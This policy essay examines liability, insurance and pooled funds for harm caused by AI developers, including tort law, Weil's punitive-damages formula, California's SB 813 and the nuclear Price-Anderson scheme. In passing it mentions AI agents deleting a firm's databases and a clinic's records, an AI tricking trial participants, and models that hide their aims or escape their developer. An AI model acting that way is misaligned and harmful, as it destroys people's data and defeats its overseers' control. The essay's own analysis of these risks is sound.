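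Developers can also conceal the evidence for the benefits they promise. When Amazon Data Services (2024) asked for special electricity rates in Ohio, it relied on an economic impact study that it had filed under seal. FAS's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that some of the agreements could be obtained only through public-records requests. Companies have a fair reason to hide details that would reveal their expansion plans to competitors, but that reason hardly applies to the size of an exit fee. A published tariff avoids much of this problem because anyone can read the minimum terms.

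### What technology companies pledged in 2026

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centres and to pay for all the required grid upgrades. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic is not among the seven, although three of its main cloud providers are.

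SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump's voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026) describes the companies' White House pledge as voluntary, and Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. A household whose bill rises would therefore have no obvious way to enforce it, although a speaker quoted in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) said the companies were making themselves "accountable" to the president and the American people.

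The promises become binding when a utility puts them in a contract or a regulator puts them in a tariff. Regulators can test the pledge by proposing a tariff that makes data centres pay the full cost of the infrastructure built for them, whether or not they use it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed Ohio's tariff before they signed the pledge, so their response to a stricter one would show whether they have changed their minds.

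### Signs of a weak contract

The easiest weakness to spot is a contract much shorter than the life of the equipment. Duke is building gas turbines for $3.2 billion that should last 35 years, while North Carolina's minimum contracts for data centres run for 10 to 15, according to WHQR's *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan* (2026). If data centres were paying off the whole cost in equal yearly amounts over 35 years, about $1.8 billion would remain unpaid if they left after 15 years, and about $2.3 billion if they left after 10. Other customers might need the power by then, but they would bear the risk that they don't. The state's new rates include a temporary charge for stranded generation while Duke works out a better method.

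Protection also depends on who signed the contract and what backs the promise. A parent company's guarantee may be capped at a small part of the debt, and security can shrink faster than the amount still owed, as it does under the Ohio rules. New terms may not apply to older contracts. In Ohio, data centres that signed before the tariff took effect have a minimum payment of 60% instead of 85%.

### Why contracts cannot protect everyone

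The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain to settle who should bear a harm, provided that bargaining costs little and their rights are clear. Grid upgrades come close to meeting these conditions. The utility knows roughly what the lines will cost, the developer cannot operate without them, and a regulator can represent a million households. The loss cannot be much more than the cost of the equipment, so a bank can issue a letter of credit to cover it.

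A clinic in Brazil that loses its records to a rogue AI agent has no such chance to bargain. Neither the clinic nor the developer knows beforehand that the clinic will be the victim, and the clinic has nothing to withhold until the developer offers protection. A contract can give rights to people who never signed it, so a cloud provider could insist that a developer compensate anyone its models injure. But the provider would be using its bargaining power to protect strangers, and the developer would charge for the extra risk or rent computers elsewhere. Nor would any bank guarantee a $10 trillion loss, which is about 40 times the cash Anthropic had after its listing.

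Lancaster's residents are hardly better protected against such a disaster than the clinic is. The agreement limits the data centre's noise and water use, but it would give patients no claim against the developer if a model trained there shut down their hospital.

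## Liability for harm to outsiders

People who never signed a contract with a developer can still sue it under tort law, which determines when people must pay for harm they cause. The clinic in Brazil could try this if an American developer's agent wiped the clinic's records. A successful claim compensates the victim, and the prospect of being sued gives developers a financial reason to be careful. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so the rules vary from state to state.

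### What an injured person must prove

The usual claim is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

Proving the breach is usually the hardest part. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, not building the model doesn't count as one. In *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil compares this with a road accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether she needed such a large car or should have made the trip. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even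 if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Although most tugs had none, the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a court could find that AI developers were careless to leave out a cheap test, even if all of them left it out.

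Many American courts also refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If a model knocks out a power grid, a patient whose ventilator stops has a recognised injury, but a café that loses a week's trade probably has no claim. In a large disaster, the developer might therefore owe much less than the harm it did, even if it could pay for all of it.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky however much care people take. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the injuries that result. Weil wants courts to apply the same rule to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. Very few companies train frontier models, which is the activity Weil has in mind, so it is uncommon even if a developer points out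 that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

Product liability is a third possibility. Since the 1960s, most American states have made sellers strictly liable for products with dangerous defects. If the fault lies in the design, however, many states require the claimant to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to what she would have to prove in a negligence case. She may also have to persuade the judge that an AI model is a product, because courts have often treated software as a service. In 2025, though, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over a teenager's suicide.

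California has removed one excuse. Since January 2026, a developer sued there cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Europe's new rules

The European Union has made product liability claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

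The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If the claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove this without excessive difficulty and she shows that her claim is likely to be right.

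Developers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The defence might cover misaligned behaviour that no existing test could detect.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and loss or corruption of data (unless they use it for work at all). A patient injured in a failed operation could sue the developer, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its records.

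The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the hospital. The European Commission published it in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier for businesses as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The hospital now has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

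### Why a $10 trillion loss deters so little

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects the care that people and companies take to avoid accidents. An example illustrates the main result. Suppose a new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and the developer can pay at most $237 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's cash after its listing.

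Expected harm: 0.0001 × $10,000 billion = **$1 billion**

Expected damages: 0.0001 × $237 billion = **$23.7 million**

The developer faces only 2.4% of the harm it expects to cause.

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $100 million on safety. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $11.85 million in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about damages would not spend the money.

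Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when the injurer cannot pay in full. For example, a cheaper precaution might cost $20 million and also halve the risk. Under strict liability, it would again save the developer only $11.85 million, so the developer would not take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution a court would require owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution would then save the developer the whole $23.7 million, so the developer would take it. This works only if courts know which precaution to require, and even negligence would not make the developer spend $100 million.

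These figures count only damages. If a disaster destroyed a company worth $1.1 trillion, its shareholders would lose all of that. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, their expected loss is $110 million. Halving the risk would be worth $55 million to them, enough to justify the $20 million precaution but not the $100 million one.

Small companies become judgment-proof at much lower damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to start-ups that sell legal help from AI, whose limited funds might not cover even an ordinary run of bad advice. These start-ups also often limit their liability by contract, which binds the customers who accept the limit but normally not outsiders. This is one of the few ways in which outsiders are better off than customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether the largest developers could pay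 damages of about $20 billion. Anthropic could now pay that from cash, so ordinary liability should give it a strong reason to avoid accidents of that size.

### Punishing the smaller accident

Since a court cannot collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, normally to punish and deter. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part, and a hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

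The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the developer had a good chance of avoiding it, the award would have to be larger. Weil allows for this in the formula he gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- S is the punitive award to one victim.
- N is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for.
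- C_P is that victim's ordinary compensation.
- C_T is all the payable harm the developer should have expected to cause.
- E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury halves the risk, E_P is 1; if it cuts the risk by only a tenth, E_P is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of that measure over all payable harms.

In the $10 trillion example, the developer escapes $976.3 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, so N is $976.3 million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident that injures 100 people and does $500,000 of harm to each. The harm totals $50 million, so the expected payable harm, C_T, is $500,000. If the last term is 1, each victim receives $976.3 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $98 billion, which the developer could pay.

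The answer depends heavily on how common such accidents are.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Accidents for each catastrophe | Punitive damages needed per accident | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $9.8 billion | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | $98 billion | Yes |
| 0.41% | 41 | $237 billion | Only with everything it has |
| 0.1% | 10 | $976 billion | No |

Weil accepts this limit. He writes that punitive damages could work if there were 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but would probably fail if there were only 10. A model that hides its aims until it can do great damage might give no warning, and nobody knows how likely that is.

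American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. It overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. According to *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical essay on the ruling, the Court reasoned that people must have fair notice of how severely a state may punish them.

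Punitive damages would have to be 200 times the compensation in Weil's clinical trial, and nearly 2,000 times the compensation to reach the $98 billion award. At nine times the compensation, the victims would receive $450 million in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying that amount adds $4.5 million to the developer's expected bill, raising it from 2.4% to 2.8% of the expected harm.

When courts review punitive damages, they may compare the award with the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the compensation partly for this reason. But only potential harm to the person suing counts in this comparison, and in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming other people. Weil's proposed award would be based mostly on the danger to people other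 than the person suing.

Ordinary law would have to change too, because punitive damages now require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to drop that requirement. A statute would give developers fair notice of the penalty, which might help address the Supreme Court's concern, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

Another critic, Trout, doubts in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts could find enough small harms that go along with the catastrophic risk. He also thinks such awards would give developers a very noisy signal about which risks to reduce. A jury that mistook a 1-in-10,000 risk for a 1-in-1,000 risk would set the award at close to $1 trillion and bankrupt the company. Trout prefers a government programme that charges developers according to their risk.

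Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the size of the risk, and that a jury does so later, after the accident has shown how the system fails. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because his formula uses the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before the release. The accident may show experts which dangers to study, but it should not raise their estimate of how likely those dangers were.

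Developers could also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger, and the last term of his formula is meant to reduce it by increasing awards when the same precautions would address both. Someone would still have to measure how much the precautions overlap, and he has asked AI safety researchers for help.

### Making shareholders pay the rest

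In 1991, the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for torts. Once a company had paid all the damages it could, each shareholder would owe part of the remainder in proportion to her holding, in addition to what she had invested. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the remainder, even if other shareholders could not pay their part. Shares could therefore still trade at a single price, and investors would not have to keep track of each other's wealth.

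If a company worth $1.1 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm and paid $237 billion, its shareholders would owe the remaining $9.763 trillion, or about $8.88 for every dollar of stock they held before the disaster.

| Shareholder | Value of the shares before the disaster | Further debt |
|---|---|---|
| Saver in an index fund | $1,000 | $8,900 |
| Small investor | $10,000 | $88,800 |
| Founder | $18 billion | $160 billion |

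The founder could not pay his $160 billion debt, because most of his fortune was in shares that are now worthless. A court could take the roughly $260 million he received for the shares he sold in the offering, about 0.2% of what he owes. If the small investor owns a house worth more than her $88,800 debt, she could have to pay in full for a release she had no power to stop. The saver's fund would probably legally own her shares, so it would have to sell its other investments to pay.

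At a 1-in-10,000 risk, the rule would give the small investor an expected debt of only about $9, so the share price would hardly fall. Shareholders together, however, would now bear nearly all of the $1 billion in expected harm, so a board that served them would buy the $100 million precaution. But a sensible investor would fear a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing her house far more than a certain loss of $9.

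Investors would sell at the first sign of trouble, so the law would need a rule for deciding which shareholders are liable. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge whoever held shares when victims filed their claims, or when managers first knew such claims were very likely, if that was earlier. A court-appointed official could bill each shareholder, much as a tax office would. It is possible to bill several million people, but it would be hard to collect from the many who lived abroad or had no savings left after the disaster.

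Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, objected in 1992 that the shares would move to people who could not or would not pay. A foreign fund with no other assets could buy them and sell wealthy Americans contracts that tracked the share price. The shareholders would then be as judgment-proof as the company.

There are precedents for making shareholders liable for more than they invested. Until 1931, shareholders in California companies were personally liable for a proportionate part of the companies' debts, and businesses there still raised money. Shareholders in American banks could once owe up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing their investment. A similar limit set at the shares' market value would cap the small investor's extra loss at $10,000, but it would raise at most $1.1 trillion, or 11% of the harm.

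For a developer like Anthropic, a better version would hold only the shareholders who control the company liable. It would do almost nothing to compensate victims of a $10 trillion disaster. But the founders, who are the shareholders able to delay a release, could no longer count on keeping the money they had taken out of the company.

### Who caused the harm, and when a court decides

Every claim so far works only if the victim can show whose model harmed her. Suppose an agent wipes the clinic's records and leaves no trace of its origin, and three developers are equally likely to have built it. There is a 33% chance that any given one of them is responsible. Courts normally require more than 50%, so the clinic loses against all three.

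In 1980 California's Supreme Court relaxed this rule for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that could cause cancer in their daughters. The women could not identify which company had made the DES their mothers took, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This approach suits AI less well because one model may be far more dangerous than another, whereas DES was the same whoever made it. Logs that link an agent to its developer would help the clinic more than a market-share rule would.

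Some harms involve too many intermediaries for anyone to sue over them. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the market leader then rushes out a system that hurts someone. The first company made the accident more likely, but no court would hold it responsible. Voters also could not sue over an election distorted by AI-written lies.

Misuse is the most disputed case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, but Ball thinks this test does not work for intelligence, because nearly everything people do depends on it. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and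 asks whether the person who sells the water should pay for everything that intelligent beings do afterwards. He also expects victims to sue whoever is richest. If an agent built by a small Chinese start-up on Anthropic's model harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if the start-up was to blame.

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a request for help with a cyberattack and close the account. The phone company is a poor comparison because it does not listen to calls. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that economic studies tend to find developers best placed to prevent harm cheaply. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm done by others if the operator's own security was inadequate. Ball's objection is stronger for models whose weights are public, because the developer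 can no longer monitor their use or restore safeguards that someone has removed.

Another objection is that courts move too slowly. Judges cannot announce a rule before someone brings a case, and large cases take years, while developers release new models every few months. Weil answers that developers respond to the damages they expect, so a legislature could change their behaviour by passing a clear rule before any accident. He would add compulsory insurance for developers who underestimate the danger.

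Suing a developer in another country also takes longer. An American court may tell the Brazilian clinic to sue in Brazil, and the clinic would then have to get the Brazilian judgment enforced where the developer keeps its money. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

### Whether liability would block useful models

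Ball worries that a single bad ruling could delay the American AI industry by months in its competition with China. Juries without expertise would set the first safety standards, and similar injuries can lead to very different awards. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns struggling to buy insurance. He adds that only about half the money from American tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

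Weil replies that strict liability discourages a release only when the expected harm exceeds the benefits, in which case society should want the developer to wait. He also argues that strict liability is simpler for courts than negligence, because they do not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and that it rewards developers for inventing new precautions.

His first reply holds only if the developer collects most of the benefits. In the earlier release gamble, the company had a 99% chance of gaining $20 billion and a 1% chance of doing $3 trillion of harm. Suppose users would also gain $15 billion in the good case, without paying for it:

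0.99 × ($20 billion + $15 billion) − 0.01 × $3,000 billion = **+$4.65 billion**

The release now does more good than harm overall, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose $10.2 billion and would cancel it. Weil would solve this by subsidizing useful AI, which would preserve the developer's incentive to reduce the danger. A government would have to judge the benefits correctly, which may be as hard as judging the risk.

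### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

Ball would replace part of the liability system with inspections. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could volunteer for certification and yearly audits. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence for being lax, every developer that body had certified would lose immunity, so developers would have a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

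The immunity would not cover a model that escaped from its developer and attacked the clinic by itself. But if a criminal used a certified model to do the same damage, the clinic could sue only the criminal, who probably could not be found or could not pay.

Ball's plan has one clear advantage for catastrophic losses, because an audit happens before the harm and can work even when the developer could never pay for the damage. But one of his softer variants would limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage. Liability deters large developers best in these incidents, because they can pay for the damage, but this variant would keep liability only for disasters, where it deters least. It would also block most of the cases in which Weil hopes courts will award punitive damages for misuse.

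California considered a similar exchange in SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) identifies the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. The law firm Pillsbury described the first version as a "certification shield" that gave certified developers a defence against some claims. A later summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) states more precisely that courts would presume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A claimant in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might have changed less than "shield" suggests, though a jury could have given it great weight.

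The legislature removed the presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop rules for approving independent auditors. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

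A developer can therefore show the jury a good audit, but the clinic can still argue that the audit missed the fault. If the auditor found the fault and the developer did not fix it, the audit report could help the clinic's case. Since SB 813 offers no immunity, a developer with something to hide has little reason to volunteer for an audit.

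## Insurance, compulsory cover and pooled funds

A court judgment compensates people only to the extent that someone can pay it. Under a liability insurance policy, the developer pays a yearly premium and the insurer pays damages up to a limit, even if the developer has gone bankrupt. Because the insurer may have to pay, it also has a reason to check how careful the developer is. However, hardly any insurers sell cover for frontier AI on the scale that outsiders would need.

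### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers look for many separate risks, with odds they can estimate and losses that have an upper limit. Suppose 10,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a software fault. If the faults are independent, an insurer covering all the companies expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If the companies all use the same AI model and any fault would hit them all at once, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

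The odds of an AI loss are hard to estimate because there is so little history. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) lists losses from false AI output and AI lawsuits that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The think-tank report was sponsored by Fathom, the organisation behind California's SB 813. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI. The riskiest companies may therefore be the keenest to buy cover (adverse selection), and any company may grow careless once insured (moral hazard).

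In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, rated generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS reports that AI failed three, including those for the largest possible loss and how much the insurer can know, and had trouble with five more.

These ratings are for AI in general. Frontier developers are even harder to insure, because insurers have only a handful of them to average losses over and nobody can estimate the maximum damage one could cause.

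### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Most business policies don't mention AI, so they probably cover ordinary injuries that it causes. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" cover, according to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The insurer Berkley goes further, excluding claims arising from "any actual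 or alleged use" of AI by anyone, as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports. Under that wording, an injured person who alleges in her complaint that AI was used could void the cover that would have paid her.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the rollout so far as limited. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often confirm that they cover AI, though Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written with intruders in mind, but nobody had broken in at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, when a coding agent with valid credentials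 deleted the firm's databases and backups in nine seconds.

Gaps in insurance cover hurt outsiders most when a small company causes the harm. A clinic that misdiagnoses a patient while using an AI tool may have few assets besides its insurance. If the policy excludes AI, the patient may win her case but collect very little.

The developers themselves have very little cover. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Semafor notes that the sources disputed the figure. If it was right, the cover would have paid 0.3% of a $100 billion loss.

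A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re offered at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He gains from talk of a shortage because he sells this kind of insurance, but Anthropic's S-1 supports his claim. Anthropic warned in the filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also gave a more ordinary warning, quoted by National Law Review, that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, which could leave it with large uninsured losses.

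OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Unless a captive buys reinsurance from other insurers, its payouts come from the developer's own money.

### The nuclear scheme, layer by layer

American insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities wanted to build nuclear reactors and nobody could say what the worst accident would cost. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025.

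1. **Private insurance.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. This is a lifetime limit for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the limit.
2. **Payments from every operator.** If damages exceed $500 million, the owner of every reactor in the scheme pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened.
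3. **A surcharge.** If a court finds that even this may be too little, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. **Congress.** If the money runs out, Congress must decide whether more disaster relief is needed.

With 95 reactors in the scheme, the first three layers come to:

$500 million + 95 × $158 million + 95 × $7.9 million = **about $16.3 billion**

The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives a total of $15.5 billion because it excludes the surcharge. The industry's liability stops there. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an insurance-industry report, describes the government as a third tier that covers the rest, but Congress has promised only to consider paying.

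The scheme worked well in the one serious test it has had, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and insurers advanced living expenses to families who evacuated. The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer.

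No accident has reached the second layer. A disaster like Fukushima would exhaust it. In 2016 Japan's government put the total cost of that accident at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, although this includes dismantling the plant. Federal rules also limit each owner's payments to about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

### Trout's two proposals for AI

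Cristian Trout has done the most to adapt this model to AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and would gain if the law required developers to buy it, though he states that the company did not fund his research. He wants the law to make clear that developers are liable, and then to require them to buy insurance. He does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

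*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring the few developers at the frontier to insure specific catastrophes for about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude events insurers usually avoid, such as attacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not count because a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent.

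Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that they might not sell much more than $500 million of it. That price would be at least 27 times the rate for a site with one reactor. He would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government could force insurance companies into a joint pool, which would charge more than a mutual. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

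An extra $2 billion would pay for only 0.02% of a $10 trillion loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for losses that no insurer could pay. Every developer above a certain amount of computing power would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Nuclear operators once paid the government for similar protection, but their fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one.

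A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do and regularly survey experts, including the developers' own, on the odds. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to get honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the agency pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of the experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000, but the experts had predicted that only 25% would. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or +0.47. An answer that 30% gave, when the experts had predicted 45%, scores −0.41. People who sincerely hold a view tend to think it is more widespread than others do, so each expert expects to score best by answering truthfully.

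Developers would still want to keep their own fees low, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee. A harder problem is that the method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Nobody can check a 1-in-10,000 estimate against past AI catastrophes the way weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day.

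If the estimates were roughly right, the fee would restore much of the incentive to take precautions that a judgment-proof developer lacks. In the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion of harm, a $100 million precaution would halve the risk but save the developer only $11.85 million in expected damages. Trout's fee would be $1 billion, and the precaution would cut it by $500 million, so the developer would pay for it. This works only if the survey respondents rate each developer's precautions. A fee based on computing power alone would repeat the mistake in the nuclear fee.

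Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, and the government would add money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he borrows, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, $20 million of it from the government. If one developer gave the whole $5 million, the government would add nothing.

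### A $50 billion pool

The nuclear scheme's second layer is the easiest to imagine for AI. If five developers each pledged $10 billion, payable after a disaster at any one of them, the combined $50 billion would cover half of a $100 billion loss and 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss.

Half would be a large improvement. In the earlier example of a developer that failed after a $100 billion accident, the injured recovered 37.5 cents on the dollar, or $37.5 billion, because they shared $150 billion with creditors who were owed another $300 billion. With the pool, they would first receive $50 billion, including $10 billion from the failed developer. The remaining $140 billion would then be divided among $350 billion of claims, at 40 cents on the dollar, assuming that the rivals did not ask for their money back:

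$50 billion + 0.40 × $50 billion = **$70 billion**

But the rivals would have to pay just when investors were pulling out of AI companies. If each of the four could raise only $5 billion, the injured would receive about $56 billion. AI developers also cannot ask regulators to raise their prices after a bad year, as electric utilities can. Pledges would be safer if each developer had to back its pledge with a letter of credit, as some utilities already require of data centres.

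A pool can also make developers less careful. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion accident, and enough money to pay for it alone, would save $250 million in expected damages by halving that chance. If a pool paid the $50 billion and the developer owed only its own $10 billion share, halving the chance would save it just $50 million. The pool would therefore remove the developer's financial reason to spend $100 million on a precaution that halved the chance. The nuclear scheme has the same weakness, since the operator that caused the accident owes no more per reactor to the second layer than any other operator.

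The remedy is to make the responsible developer pay first, with everything it has, and use the pool only for what remains. The other four would then have reason to watch that developer. If a rival had a 1% chance of an accident that used up the pool, each of them would face an expected bill of $100 million, and they might well pay for joint inspections. They might also use the inspections to slow a competitor, so somebody independent would have to run them.

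### Catastrophe bonds and compulsory deposits

A catastrophe bond sets money aside before a disaster. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a separate account and receive high interest. If a defined event happens, the money goes to whoever bought the protection; otherwise the investors get it back after a few years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used such bonds for earthquake cover in 2020.

Catastrophe bonds work well for earthquakes because instruments record an earthquake's strength within minutes. AI disasters have no comparable measure, and investors could argue for years about whether a model caused one. Investors also like catastrophe bonds because earthquakes rarely coincide with stock-market crashes, but a large AI disaster would probably cause a crash. The catastrophe-bond market was worth only around $50 billion in 2025, nearly all of it for natural disasters. A bond meant to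 protect outsiders would also have to pay into a fund for victims, because a payout to the developer could end up with its creditors.

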